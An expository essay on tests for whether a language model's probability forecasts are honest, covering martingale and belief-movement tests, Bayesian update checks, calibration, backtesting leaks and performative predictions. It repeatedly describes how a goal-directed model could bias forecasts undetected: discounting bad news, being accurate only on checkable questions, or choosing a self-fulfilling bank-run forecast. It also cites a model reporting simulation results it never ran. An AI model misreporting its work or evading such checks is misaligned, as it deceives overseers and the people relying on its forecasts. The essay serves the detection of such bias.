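Suppose the regulator has approved the plant, the risk of an accident is 10%, and an inspection is due. Inspectors fail 60% of the plants that later have an accident and 20% of the plants that don't. Out of 1,000 such plants, 60 fail and later have an accident, while 180 fail but don't have one. The risk after a failed inspection is therefore 60/240, or 25%. After a pass, it is 40/760, or about 5.3%.

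Before the inspection, the model should expect its later estimate to be

0.24 × 0.25 + 0.76 × 0.0526 = 0.10,

which is its present estimate. This holds for any evidence. If e stands for each possible result, then

Σ P(e) × P(X|e) = Σ P(X and e) = P(X).

This is the total-probability rule applied to a forecast over time. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. The average change must be zero, but rises and falls don't have to be equally likely. Here the estimate falls 76% of the time, by about 5 points, and rises 24% of the time, by 15.

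A tester can use this without waiting for any accidents. If a model's estimates fall by an average of two points after inspections, the model should have given lower estimates to begin with. The same applies to any group of estimates the tester can pick out beforehand, such as those above 50% or those that have just risen. If a forecaster is coherent, a tester can't use its past answers to predict whether its next estimate will rise or fall on average.

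The average has to weight each possible piece of evidence by the probability the model itself gave it. If inspectors actually fail half of all plants, the average estimate after an inspection will be 15%, even if the model follows Bayes' rule each time. A tester who gives the model mostly alarming reports will produce the same drift. A predictable change therefore shows that the model either updates badly or has wrong expectations about the evidence it will get.

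Researchers can avoid this problem by having the model generate the evidence itself. Suppose a model is predicting tosses of a coin of unknown bias, and the order of the tosses carries no information. The model's probability of heads on the next toss should then equal its probability of heads on the toss after that, averaged over the outcomes it would generate for the next toss. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Falck, Wang and Holmes formalised this check, the martingale test, for language models in 2024 and found that the models of the time failed it on simulated coin tosses and on normally distributed numbers.

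Later work partly qualified that finding. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models often start with a biased view of a coin but then broadly follow Bayesian updates, so most of their error comes from the starting bias. Broadly correct updates can still fail an exact test. *From Drift to Coherence* used multiple-choice questions, where researchers can calculate the model's exact probability for each option. The model answered the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Those answers added no outside information, yet the probabilities drifted in the early rounds.

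### Tests on streams of forecasts

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the martingale property into a test for any forecaster who revises a probability several times. It defines uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A forecaster who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting to the evidence, and one who becomes very certain with hardly any movement is probably underreacting.

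In their example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the probability that both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the tosses land heads and then tails, it moves to 50% and then to 0%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, so here it is 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. Two heads also give 5/16, and the two sequences that start with tails give 1/16 each. The average movement across the four sequences is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

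A single stream is sometimes enough to reject Bayesian updating. Starting from 50%, uncertainty can't fall by more than 0.25, so a Bayesian's expected movement can't exceed 0.25. The chance of movement above 5 is therefore at most 5%. Augenblick and Rabin later lower this threshold to 2.69. With many streams, a tester can check whether average movement differs from the average fall in uncertainty.

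People fail this test too. Other researchers had studied more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and their forecasts showed 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. An algorithm that forecasts baseball games showed slightly less movement than uncertainty reduction, and the two were nearly equal for prices on the betting exchange Betfair once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Some excess movement is therefore normal even in careful forecasters, and it doesn't point to a hidden aim.

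For a single step from p to p′, the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − p′). It is positive when the forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. The test cannot detect predictable updates that start at 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. For example, if every forecast in a data set rises from 50% to 75%, the updates are plainly predictable, but the difference is zero.

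He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, built a different test for language models that reason before they answer. They fit a straight line,

change in estimate = β₀ + β₁ × starting estimate + error,

and take the slope β₁ as the score. A Bayesian should score zero. A positive score means that high estimates tend to rise and low ones to fall, so the model grows more confident in whatever it thought at first. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

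They ran the test on six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from forecasting sites, from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and from peer reviews of machine-learning papers. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read each piece of reasoning and rated how strongly it supported the claim. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters, on about 20 problems each.

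When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on paper reviews and 0.103 on the Reddit questions. A score of 0.037 means that one step of reasoning widens the gap between a claim that starts at 10% and one that starts at 90% by about three percentage points, and the effect can build up over many steps. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

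On the forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. This helps answer the objection that the models received no new evidence between their first and last estimates and only thought for longer. A first estimate may be more hedged than a considered one, in which case estimates would move away from 50% without any flaw in the reasoning. If that fully explained the movement, the more entrenched setups would have no obvious reason to be less accurate.

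Noise also affects both tests. If a model's answers vary by three percentage points from one wording to another, each step gains 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 of movement on average, while the expected fall in uncertainty doesn't change. The plant inspection has a true expected movement of 0.0071, so a perfect Bayesian with this much wording noise would show 25% too much movement. Noise lowers the Martingale Score because a first estimate that happens to be too high tends to be followed by a fall, which looks like overreaction.

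In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected both measures for this noise and got the opposite result from He and colleagues. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments and saw the results after each batch. Another model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination. The Martingale Score was negative and movement was excessive at every step, whether the prompt gave full chemical names or only anonymous options. The estimates moved most after the first batch, when the models had the least data.

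The two studies differ in what happened between estimates. Models that only keep thinking become more set in their views, while models that receive a few noisy results seem to overreact to them. Models don't overreact to all evidence, though. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 estimates from Llama 3.1 70B during poker games. The estimates stayed closer to the odds based on the cards alone than to the odds that also account for an opponent's betting.

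### Checking each update against Bayes' rule

A tester who knows the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence can check the change in a prediction directly, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio. For a failed inspection, the ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. On the log-odds scale, the evidence adds ln 3, or about 1.10.

Imran and colleagues used the log-odds form of the rule for their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. They measured token probabilities in separate runs of a model. In one example, the model compares Shakespeare with Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author, and the evidence is the speaker's remark that they prefer reading social observers. One run gives the odds between the authors before the remark, another gives the odds after it, and others give the probability of the remark if each author is the favourite.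 The coefficient is the correlation between the change in log-odds implied by the model's own likelihoods and the actual change.

Across ten topics and 6,460 comparisons, every model had a positive coefficient, and larger models generally did better. The coefficient rose from 0.66 for a Llama 3 model with 1.2 billion parameters to 0.74 for one with 8 billion. The correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size was 0.91.

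The correlation coefficient doesn't measure the size of the updates, since it would stay the same if every change were halved. Imran and colleagues also measured size, and found that all the models updated too little. The best gradient in their main table was 0.48, against 1 for a perfect Bayesian. At that rate, a failed inspection would raise the plant's risk from 10% to 16% instead of the correct 25%. The researchers don't know why this happens, although the shortfall was greater when the evidence was worded in a less probable way. Noise in the likelihoods would also flatten the gradient. The models had only the first stage of training and at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to current assistants.

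Filbry and colleagues tested newer models over longer runs of evidence, in two games. In 20 Questions, the model tries to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, it rates how well each animal fits all the answers so far. The researchers compared the distribution from these ratings with the one Bayes' rule gives when applied to the model's own judgments about single questions and answers. The model can pass even if it is wrong about whether otters climb trees, as long as it combines its judgments correctly.

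In ProteinWorld, the model has to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to, using six available experiments. The names are fictional, and the prompt gives the prior probabilities and all the distributions, so there is one correct answer after each result. The test used five such worlds with eight proteins each, for a total of 40 runs.

Without a reasoning mode, all five models drifted far from the Bayesian answer after a few experiments. They also chose experiments less well, and by the end they gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program playing the same game did. With reasoning switched on, three newer models improved a lot. On the simple version of ProteinWorld, their answers became almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. In 20 Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

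The hard version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula, so the solver must estimate the probabilities by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program. ProteinWorld mostly tests calculation, since the prompt supplies every number. 20 Questions is closer to forecasting because the model has to supply its own likelihoods.

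Following Bayes' rule may not improve real forecasts. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. They measured the gap between each resulting distribution and the one implied by the model's own priors and likelihoods. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation. They conclude that the models' likelihoods describe the world badly, so exact calculation carries those errors into the result.

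Zellner showed in 1988 that Bayes' rule is the best way to turn a prior and a likelihood into a new distribution, on a certain measure of information. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that this measure rewards agreement with the prior and likelihood rather than closeness to the truth. An honest model could therefore fail an updating test because its direct forecast uses knowledge that its stated likelihoods leave out. For example, a model may say that inspectors fail 20% of safe plants, but its forecast after an actual failure may reflect knowledge that this particular inspectorate is lenient.

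### How firmly a model holds an estimate

Two forecasters can both say 50% and still respond differently to the same evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unknown coin should change their estimate much more after the next few tosses than someone who has seen 20 heads in 40. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current estimate the content of a belief. The belief's weight is the number of new observations that the estimate is worth.

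Someone who starts with no view about the coin and sees k heads in n tosses should put the probability of heads on the next toss at (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 32 heads in 64 tosses, this is 50%. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, it rises to 45/82, or 55%. If the original 50% came from only 10 heads in 20 tosses, the same new evidence raises it to 23/38, or 61%. Li and colleagues measure how far a model's estimate moves after 16 new tosses and calculate how many earlier tosses would explain that change.

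They gave nine open models the same evidence in two forms, as a full record of 64 tosses or as a summary of the counts. The weight should be 64 in both cases. They also asked for the estimate in two ways, as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and as the probability of heads on the next toss. Five of the models gave these weights:

| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
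|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest model's weights were no closer to 64 than those of models with 8 billion parameters. It treated its summary of 64 tosses as equivalent to 9 tosses or 25, depending on the form of the question. Li and colleagues suggest that these models store an answer without the evidence behind it and reconstruct its weight each time by rereading the prompt. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. Their weights were then between 58 and 67 for both forms of the question.

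Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record. The experiments used only coin tosses, where the amount of evidence is easy to count. For the plant, the results mean that a model might respond more or less strongly to an inspector's list of 16 faults and passes than to a sentence giving the totals. If the bad news came in one form and the good news in the other, the difference could be mistaken for a preference about the outcome.

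### Evidence for and against a favoured outcome

A goal-directed model could start with an honest estimate for the plant and then play down bad news. Testing for this requires evidence of equal strength in both directions. A failed inspection multiplies the odds of an accident by 3. Suppose that a clean audit divides them by 3. From 10%, the failed inspection raises the risk to 25% and the clean audit lowers it to 3.6%. The tester should compare these changes in log-odds, where both are 1.10, rather than in percentage points, where they are 15 and 6.4. If the two pieces of news are independent, a model that receives both should return to 10%. A model that counted the failed inspection at half strength would end at 6%.

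With many pieces of evidence, the tester can fit one gradient for evidence for an accident and another for evidence against it. If both gradients are 0.5, the model underreacts to evidence in general. If the first is 0.5 and the second is 1, it underreacts only to evidence for an accident.

The general martingale tests are poor at separating these cases. In the example of the inspection that a plant passes 76% of the time, the estimate falls by an average of 2.1 points if a model halves only the bad news, but it also falls by an average of 0.6 points if the model halves all news. Both models show too little movement in the test of movement against uncertainty. The Martingale Score can miss a bias completely because it uses only the slope of the line. If a model's estimates fall by two points on average wherever they start, the slope is zero and the whole bias is in β₀, which the score leaves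 out.

Augenblick and Rabin mention a version that suits this purpose better. A tester who knows which belief p* a forecaster is motivated to reach can multiply each change in belief by the starting distance from p*, and check whether the average is zero. For a model biased towards making accidents look unlikely, p* would be 0. Augenblick and Rabin didn't pursue this version, partly because the tester must know in advance which outcome the forecaster favours.

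The tester also needs to know how strong the evidence is. If the tester relies on the model's own likelihoods, the model can falsify those as well. It could put the share of dangerous plants that fail inspection at 30% instead of 60%, and its small response to a failed inspection would then follow from Bayes' rule. Stating the rates in the prompt prevents this but turns the forecast into a calculation. A third option is to use the same inspection figures for a plant in which the model has no stake, and compare the two responses.

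Even then, unequal responses may reflect the strength of the evidence rather than which conclusion it supports. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A forecaster with this habit would seem to discount accident reports if they were stronger than the reassuring ones. The wording also matters, since the models in Imran and colleagues' study changed their predictions less after improbable phrases.

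No published study appears to have measured whether a language model discounts evidence against an outcome it favours more than equally strong evidence for it. There is evidence that people do this. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) surveyed people about the wages they expected and found that they changed their expectations more after offers higher than they had expected. The average movement in expectations was more than five times the fall in uncertainty, and simulations suggested that measurement error alone was unlikely to explain the difference.

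The nearest work on models, *BASIL* (2025), studies how sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, distorts a model's updates. It compares the model's updated probability with the one that Bayes' rule gives from its earlier answers. The direction of this bias depends on the user, not on an outcome in the world. A user's opinion can also be real evidence. If the plant's chief engineer writes that the plant is safe, an honest model may have reason to lower its estimate of the risk.

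*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares how GPT-4o and Claude update their probabilities when judging a man or a woman. It checks the probabilities each model reported against those implied by the model's own priors and likelihoods. Both models came close to Bayes' rule overall, though they deviated from it somewhat for both genders. But 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, and most of the final probabilities were at or above 95%. Answers this close to certainty leave almost no room for one kind of evidence to count for less than another, so a test on the plant would need evidence weak enough to keep the estimates away from 0 and 1.

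## Calibration on questions that resolve

A model's answers about a plant can agree with one another and still be wrong, so a tester has to compare them with what happens. A question resolves when its outcome becomes known. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. For example, if a calibrated model puts the accident risk at 10% for each of 100 plants, about 10 of them should have an accident.

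A calibrated forecaster can still be incoherent. Suppose one in ten events on a list will happen, and a forecaster answers 10% to every question. It is calibrated on the list. But if a tester asks for the probability that each event won't happen, it answers 10% again, and the two answers add up to 20% instead of 100%.

This forecaster also knows very little. In 1973, Allan Murphy published a formula that separates calibration from knowledge. It groups forecasts by their stated probability f and compares each group with o, the share of its events that happened. If a group contains n of the N forecasts, and ō is the share of all events that happened, then

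Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n/N)(f − o)²

resolution = Σ (n/N)(o − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō).

Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is higher when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the events. The table applies the formula to 1,000 plants, 100 of which have accidents.

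| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every plant | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 30% for 200 plants (60 accidents), 5% for 800 (40 accidents) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| 50% for the same 200 plants, 1% for the same 800 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

The forecaster in the top row always states the base rate, the overall frequency of accidents. Its calibration is perfect, but it can't tell a dangerous plant from a safe one. The forecaster in the bottom row can pick out the dangerous plants, but it exaggerates so much that its Brier score is hardly better.

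*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the less informed forecaster looks better calibrated. In a conclave of 100 cardinals, someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Someone better informed gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the others. If a front-runner wins, one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true, so those forecasts look too low. Yet the informed forecaster has the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099. Part of the problem is that all 100 questions depend on a single event. If front-runners won half the time over many conclaves, the 10% forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

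### Errors that cancel out

Pooling all the forecasts can also hide a bias. Suppose a model is biased in favour of one company, which owns 500 plants with a true accident risk of 15%. Its rivals own another 500 with a true risk of 5%. The model forecasts a 10% risk for every plant. Accidents follow at 75 of the company's plants and 25 of its rivals' plants, or 10% of the total, so the pooled calibration is perfect. A tester can see that the model understated the risk for the company and overstated it for its rivals only by checking the two groups of plants separately.

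However, a model that couldn't tell the companies apart would give the same figures. The tester would also need to check whether the model had the relevant information, for example by asking about each company's safety record.

The wording of the questions can make errors cancel too. A model that plays down accidents gives too low a probability to "Will there be an accident?" and too high a probability to "Will the plant run without an accident?" If a test contains both kinds of question, the average forecast can match the share of questions that resolve to yes. The tester therefore has to decide which outcome on each question would serve the suspected goal, and compare the average probability the model gave those outcomes with how often they happened.

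Even then, a bias towards safe-looking forecasts can come from ordinary overconfidence. An overconfident model makes low probabilities too low. Accidents are rare, so it will understate their probability even if its forecasts aren't skewed to win approval. It should be just as far off on equally rare good news, such as a plant finishing its first year without a single fault. A model that skews its forecasts to win approval would understate the probability of accidents but not of good news.

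### How well calibrated current models are

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) measured calibration for several of the newest models. The researchers posed 287 yes-or-no questions as of July 1, 2026, about topics such as company earnings, central-bank decisions, drug approvals and the weather. They already knew the outcomes, but the models could search only material from before July.

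The calibration measure was expected calibration error, which sorts forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%. It takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. GPT-6 Astra had an error of 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110, so their probabilities were off by about 6 and 11 percentage points on average. They were almost equally accurate, though, with Brier scores (lower is better) of about 0.173 and 0.181. Always forecasting the base rate of 62% would have scored 0.236.

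Chance produces some calibration error, because 287 questions leave fewer than 30 for each bin. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose answers were spread evenly over the bins would have an expected calibration error of about 0.06. Astra's error is therefore consistent with perfect calibration, but Opus's is probably too large to be due to chance. Searching for information reduced the error of seven of the eight models. The exception was the small Qwen3.6-35B, whose error rose from 0.125 to 0.139 even though its accuracy improved.

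Expected calibration error ignores whether forecasts were too high or too low, so it can't reveal a bias towards one kind of outcome. Wang et al. did not split their results by which outcome a model might favour, although some of their questions would suit such a test. For example, one asked whether the company behind Kimi K3 would release it by the end of July, and Kimi K3 was one of the forecasters. In some runs, the GPT models left more than 20 questions unanswered, mostly because they declined political ones, so a test for political bias would have had little data.

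Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, applied Murphy's formula to an older model. They took 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and asked for a probability without letting the models search. They report these figures for Claude Opus, without stating the version:

| Questions that resolved | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
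|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| From June 30, 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

A reliability of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points. Perfect calibration would have improved the Brier score on the later questions only from 0.193 to 0.181. Most of the error came from not knowing what would happen, since the model's resolution was just 16% of the uncertainty. Some of the later outcomes may have been in the training data, although Li, Li and Cong treat the later questions as new to the models. Their list of training dates shows that three of the four Claude models had training data from after June 2025.

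A live test rules out memorized outcomes, because the models answer before anyone knows the results. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compares four models with the betting market on all 104 matches of the tournament. Claude's expected calibration error was 0.116 for the result it gave the highest probability in each match, though with so few matches, much of that error could be due to chance. The market had a better Brier score than all four models.

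The larger live tests mostly report accuracy. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters in the July 2026 results. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

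In early 2026, Metaculus compared bots with professional forecasters on the same questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On 99 questions, a team of the best bots scored −1.25 against a team of ten professionals (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero is a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. When forecasters were scored individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

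A Brier score this low limits how badly calibrated the forecasts can be, because miscalibration adds to the score. The forecasts could still be biased on a few subjects, since that would barely change an average over hundreds of questions.

A system can also get a good score by copying other people's forecasts. On ForecastBench, the systems see a market price for some questions. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by repeating that price. A model's record on such questions is weak evidence of how it would assess a plant that nobody is betting on. Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites to prevent copying.

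### Calibration before and after post-training

Pre-training rewards accurate probabilities, but later training often doesn't. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI (2023) on how training on human ratings can harm calibration by concentrating a model's probabilities on too few answers. The paper also compared two versions of Llama 2 and found that the one with only pre-training was well calibrated, while the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was phrased.

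*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and worse afterwards, even when they become more accurate. It attributes this to the incentives tests create. Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Chat models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

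Training a model only to get answers right can have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with rewards for correct answers. The model's average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence error from 0.312 to 0.362. The reward ignored the model's confidence, so a confident mistake scored the same as a hesitant one.

Post-training can improve calibration if the reward is a proper scoring rule. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares a model with versions of it trained on several such rules, using 965 forecasting questions not used in training. Every trained version had a better Brier score and a lower calibration error than the original, and training on the logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error. This is better evidence about forecasting than the maths result. The training also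 lowered many of the forecast probabilities, so a model that assigns lower probabilities to accidents after post-training hasn't necessarily acquired a goal.

Developers can also correct forecasts after the model has made them. A common method, Platt scaling, multiplies every forecast's log-odds by one constant and adds another, with both constants fitted to past outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a case where this improved a language model's Brier score on 177 Metaculus questions from 0.0999 to 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Such a correction can remove a bias that affects all forecasts equally, so a tester checking whether the model has a goal should examine the uncorrected forecasts as well. It would not remove the bias in the example of the two companies, where the errors went in opposite directions and the pooled calibration was already perfect.

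### The faults of backtesting

Live tests can take months, so researchers often use backtests, in which they ask a model about past events while trying to restrict it to information available beforehand. Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe several ways backtests can go wrong.

Sometimes the date of the test reveals the answer. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the question is being graded in 2025 can infer that the answer is no. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason.

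Date-limited searches also let later information through. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page, supposedly from January, about a Nobel Peace Prize that the committee announced in October. Even when the dates are correct, the ranking of results can reveal later events. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" in articles from before 2020, many of the top results concerned US politics, a connection that hardly existed before the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

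A model's official training cutoff is also not a reliable boundary of its training data. GPT-4o's was October 2023, and it initially denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it produced the correct date of their meeting, November 15. The researchers acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since in October the press had discussed a possible visit.

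These leaks can make an overconfident model look calibrated. Suppose events happen only 80% of the time when a model gives them a 90% chance. If the answers to half of those questions leak and the model gets all of them right, the events happen 90% of the time overall, which matches the model's forecasts.

The choice of questions can have the opposite effect and make an honest model look biased. Many backtests generate questions from news reports, which are more likely to cover events that happened than events that didn't. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 plants have accidents, and that reporters cover 90% of those plants and 30% of the rest. The news then covers 90 plants with accidents and 270 without. A question set based on this coverage would have an accident rate of 25%, and a model that correctly said 10% would seem to underestimate the risk. Some questions generated this way are also too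 specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as one about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in their backtest. They built an archive of 20 million news pages captured before July 1. A language model checked the timing of other web pages without seeing the question or the answer, and withheld 16% of them. When the same model reread 3,087 pages more carefully, it found only 14 that it had let through despite later information. The archive alone gave the forecasting models about four fifths of the improvement they got from full search, so leaks through the web can't explain most of that improvement. Question selection remains a weak point because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, some questions were written when the outcomes were already visible.

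### Conditions that never occur

The question of whether a plant will have an accident resolves yes or no, but if the question is conditional on the regulator approving the plant, it resolves yes or no only after an approval. In the framework Paleka and colleagues used for their consistency checks, a conditional question can resolve to "None" if its condition fails, and the forecast then can't be scored.

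This means that false forecasts conditional on rare events carry very little expected penalty. An error of d in P(X|A) adds the usual d² to the expected Brier score only if A happens, so the expected penalty is P(A) × d². For the false plant figure, that is 0.6 × 0.07², or about 0.003. If approval had only a 1% chance, the penalty would be about 0.00005. Among 1,000 questions with conditions that rare, only about ten would be scored.

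The overall accident forecast is an indirect check, because it resolves even after a refusal. If the model doesn't change its other figures and keeps its overall forecast coherent with them, the overall forecast will be off by P(A) × d. For the plant, this is the difference between 0.068 and 0.026. But the expected penalty for this error is P(A)² × d², which is even smaller. With a 1% chance of approval, the overall forecast would be off by 0.0007, far too little to notice.

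The conditions that do occur are also not a random sample. Suppose the regulator approves the 600 plants with the best safety files out of 1,000. A tester can check the model's forecasts for those plants, but not its forecasts of what would happen if the regulator approved the other 400, where a falsely reassuring forecast could do the most harm. If the regulator reads the forecasts before deciding, they also influence which forecasts a tester can check.

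A single event, such as the 2024 US election, can leave many forecasts unchecked. Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about US politics and the economy in 2025. A good forecaster would estimate each answer twice, once assuming a Republican win and once assuming a Democratic win, and then average the two, weighted by each party's chance of winning. Because Donald Trump won, only the estimates that assumed a Republican win can be scored directly.

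When the condition in a conditional question fails, the question becomes counterfactual and its answer can never be observed. For example, if a regulator doesn't approve a plant, nobody will find out whether there would have been an accident if it had. Some of the predictions that Hubinger and colleagues want from a model are of this kind, because they concern research that nobody is going to do.

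### From short-term questions to unresolvable ones

Most evidence on calibration concerns events a few weeks or months away. The questions in Wang and colleagues' test had time limits of up to 184 days, with a median of 62. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known outcomes are mostly those with the shortest time limits. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in stressing the limitations of tests that favour AI, but this point applies to any test that has run for only a short time.

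A good record on these questions is some evidence that a model's longer forecasts are calibrated too. A model needs some grasp of its own uncertainty to be calibrated across hundreds of unrelated subjects, and it would probably keep some of that grasp for events two years away. But long-term forecasts can depend on different knowledge. To judge whether an industrial plant will have an accident this month, a model can rely mostly on how often similar plants have accidents. Over 20 years, the risk also depends on corrosion, later owners and future safety rules.

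Performance varies by subject even among questions that resolve quickly. Li, Li and Cong found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.129 on weather questions and 0.229 on geopolitical ones. The older Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on the same geopolitical questions, although there were only 34 of them. A tester can partly address the difficulty of testing long-range forecasts by checking whether calibration gets worse from one month to six months to a year. If it does, there is little reason to trust the model's 20-year forecasts.

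Coherence tests don't need outcomes, so they can test some forecasts that calibration can't. Paleka and colleagues created 3,000 consistency checks for questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Researchers can check those forecasts for consistency now and compare them with events later, though they can't make that later comparison for counterfactual questions.

Calibration on questions that resolve is weaker evidence about other questions if the model has a goal than if it is merely unreliable. An honest model's mistakes on short-term questions give some idea of its mistakes elsewhere. A model with a goal may have a reason to be accurate on the questions that someone will check and to misreport only the others. Good calibration is strong evidence that a model isn't biasing all its forecasts about plants, but almost no evidence that it isn't biasing only those for plants it expects the regulator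 to refuse, since forecasts about plants that are never built can't be checked.

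## Predictions that influence what happens

The calibration and coherence checks work best when a forecast has no effect on the event it predicts. Researchers call a forecast performative if making it changes the probability of that event. A performative forecast can be coherent and perfectly calibrated and still determine which of several outcomes occurs.

### A bank run with more than one true forecast

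In a bank run, many depositors withdraw their money at once because they fear that the bank will fail. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run. Readers see the figure before deciding whether to withdraw. If the newspaper publishes p, the chance of a run becomes

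f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after everyone has read it. This formula has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Any other forecast would be wrong once published. For example, publishing 30% would calm depositors slightly, and the real chance would be 24.6%.

If the newspaper publishes 10% for each of 100 such banks, about 10 will have runs. If it publishes 90%, about 90 will. The forecasts are calibrated either way, and they are coherent if the model's probabilities of a run and of no run add up to 100%. A model that benefits from bank failures can therefore choose 90% and cause about 80 more runs without making an error. A tester could notice this only by knowing what would have happened if the newspaper had published 10%. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* set aside this kind of case when it argued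 that a goal must bias a model's probabilities somewhere.

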